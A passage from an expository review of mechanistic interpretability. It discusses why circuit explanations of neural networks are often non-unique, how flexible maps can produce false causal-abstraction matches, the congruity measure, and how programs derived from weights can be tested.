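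Repeating the experiment on other networks and logic gates produced the same problem. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that began with formulas. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates, possibly because the network then had less spare capacity in which other explanations could fit.

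Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that each reproduced those layers' output. This count doesn't show how many formulas would pass an interchange test on a large network, where listing all the possibilities is impractical.

In the paper's experiments, choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. The paper also discusses the view that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Such an explanation may well be enough for many practical purposes, but it does not justify the claim that a network computes `both` and not `only_x`.

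### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Rotating a layer's coordinates gives an experimenter some freedom to find a match. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens if the experimenter may use any reversible map. They prove that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that solves the task, provided that:

- the possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on;
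- in every layer, different inputs lead to different internal states;
- in every layer, each output has some state that produces it;
- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

The result holds because the map, in effect, carries out the algorithm itself, whatever the network does. If no two inputs lead to the same state, the state identifies the input, so the map can compute any variable of the algorithm from the state and store it in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the reversed map only has to return a state that produces the output the algorithm requires, and by assumption one always exists.

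This result does not apply to the two-unit XOR network, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) lead to the same state and no map can separate them again. Large networks rarely discard this much information. Sutter and colleagues prove that, without rounding, transformers with random weights almost surely give every input its own state.

Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show that gradient descent can find such maps. In one task, indirect object identification, the network reads a sentence that introduces Juana and Kristi and then has Kristi giving something, and it should name Juana as the recipient. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Using a neural network as the map, they matched this algorithm with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters.

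Only models with at least 160 million parameters had learned the task, but the algorithm could be matched with models of every size. Before any training, the IIA was 100%. A model with random weights has no mechanism for identifying recipients, so this score reflects only the power of the map. Maps restricted to rotations came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their scores roughly tracked the model's accuracy.

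The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that it will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the IIA on the test sentences was low. They conclude that generalisation should be central to such tests.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, reply that the result is less damaging than it looks. It resembles an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any physical object implements almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm even if only a complicated map reveals it, because an experimenter can use the map to control the network. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do in cases nobody has examined,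 which a map fitted to particular inputs won't help to do. They cite experiments in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict how a model handles changed versions of a task, such as prices in another currency.

This reply treats the match's success on new inputs, rather than the match itself, as the evidence, which seems right. It also implies that readers can learn little from a single IIA figure unless the experimenter reports the kind of map, the score on new inputs, and the score on an untrained network of the same size.

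### False matches with linear maps

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that allowing only linear maps does not avoid the problem. It describes cases in which a linear map joins two unrelated directions in a layer, one that separates the inputs by some property and one that controls the output.

A made-up example is a network with two internal numbers, g and v. The number g represents the gender of a sentence's subject, with −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Nothing later in the network uses g, so changing it doesn't affect the verb. The verb depends on v, and is "are" if v is positive and "is" otherwise. Both "the man" and "the woman" are singular, so v = −1 for both.

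Now the experimenter uses a reversible linear map to describe the state with the coordinates g and v − g. The state for "man" becomes (−1, 0), and the state for "woman" becomes (1, −2). Replacing the first coordinate of "man" with that of "woman" gives (1, 0). In the original coordinates, this is g = 1 and v = 0 + 1 = 1, so the verb changes to "are". The map created this connection between gender and verb number, but the intervention makes it look as if the network uses the subject's gender to decide between singular and plural.

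Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such a false match in a real language model, Pythia-1B, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They prove that linear maps can always produce a false match if the two directions exist and separate the states clearly enough. They also prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

The gender example is harmless because nobody would propose that algorithm. The other example concerns a variable that researchers had seriously proposed, the carry in addition. To add 27 and 64, a person adds 7 and 4, gets 11, and carries the 1. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, solves such problems with 99.1% accuracy, so it might also compute a carry. If it does, swapping in the supposed carry from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change the answer from 91 to 81. With the more flexible map, swaps of this kind worked well in several layers.

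They then removed the two directions that the map had found. Accuracy fell only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% when they removed random directions. A carry occurs in 45 of the 100 possible combinations of final digits, so removing the only record of it should have caused far more errors. Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the result is strong evidence but not proof. They conclude that matching the network under interventions is necessary but not sufficient for a program to be a faithful description.

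### Comparing mechanisms without naming them

If many explanations fit one network, it may be more useful to compare the sets of networks that each explanation fits. Sun and Toneva define two interpretations, meaning algorithms at a chosen level of detail, as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Under this definition, the two XOR programs differ if even one network implements the first but not the second. The two-unit network is an example when only matches with its own units count.

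Nobody can list all networks that implement an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from a sample. Given two networks, they create variants of each by changing components that don't contribute to its behaviour. They check whether a network's internal states are more similar to those of its own variants or to those of the other network. They measure similarity by how well a linear map turns one set of states into the other.

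If the two networks share an interpretation, the other network should be the closer one about half the time. If they don't, a network's own variant should nearly always be closer. Let q be the average share of comparisons in which the variant is closer. The score, called congruity, is

1 − |2q − 1|,

which is 1 when q = 1/2 and 0 when q = 1.

In a test on 600 networks for recognising permutations, networks built from the same procedure had high congruity scores. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the four sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures, so it reflected both the exact procedure and the broader type of method.

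Sun and Toneva also applied it to language models that identify recipients in sentences. Earlier studies found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this and Pythia models another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but 0.13 between them. In a third experiment, they compared how GPT-2 identifies parts of speech with how it predicts the next word or punctuation mark. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens and higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which both depend largely on grammar.

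These last results are harder to check because nobody knows the true algorithms. The method also has to identify which components don't matter before changing them, and it relied on published circuits for the recipient task. If several circuits explain the same behaviour, as Méloux and colleagues found, the choice of circuit could affect the result. Sun and Toneva prove bounds that connect similar internal states with equivalent interpretations, but the bounds weaken when an interpretation leaves out most of the network's detail.

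Congruity could be used to test an extracted program without matching individual variables. An experimenter could compile the program with Tracr, create variants of the compiled network, and compare them with the original network. The result would be most convincing if rival programs with the same outputs scored clearly lower.

### Two views of the evidence

On one view, a short program that matches a network is good evidence about the network's mechanism if it was derived from the weights. Each line of a program that Huang and colleagues obtain by pruning corresponds to something in the network, so if a few lines are enough, the network's other parts probably contribute little on the tested inputs. A program found by searching for a fit to the outputs is evidence only about the outputs.

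Geiger and colleagues offer some support for preferring short programs. They cite evidence that neural networks, like people, tend to learn in a way that favours compact descriptions, and that networks begin to generalise when an algorithm replaces memorised answers. They present compact algorithms as good hypotheses about a network, but do not claim that matching outputs would confirm them.

A short program that matches a network may just be another solution to the task, as the two XOR programs show, so deriving the program from the weights gives better evidence of the network's mechanism than a match alone. How much better depends on whether repeated runs return the same program, because a pruning method returns one circuit even if dozens of others would have done as well.

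On the opposing view, only internal tests can show how a network works. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* contrasts causal abstraction with stories about how a network might produce its behaviour. According to *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), an algorithm is a faithful interpretation of a network if its causal mechanisms abstract those of the network under a particular alignment. The XOR example supports the demand for internal tests, since comparing outputs on the four inputs could not have distinguished the two programs. But work by Méloux, Sutter and their colleagues shows that passing an internal test isn't conclusive either, especially if the experimenter searched for the alignment with the best score.

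The two kinds of evidence work better together. Deriving a program from the weights also provides an alignment, because the derivation records where each variable is located. For example, in the programs that Huang and colleagues obtain before pruning, a linear formula links the variables to the residual stream. Keeping this alignment fixed during the test prevents the experimenter from adjusting it until the test succeeds, which can easily produce false matches.

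The experimenter would then swap each variable's value between pairs of inputs not used in the extraction, and check whether the program predicts the network's new output. Running the same swaps on a rival program with identical outputs would show whether the test can distinguish the two programs. The test would provide new information about pruned programs, because pruning evaluates each cut only by the final output.
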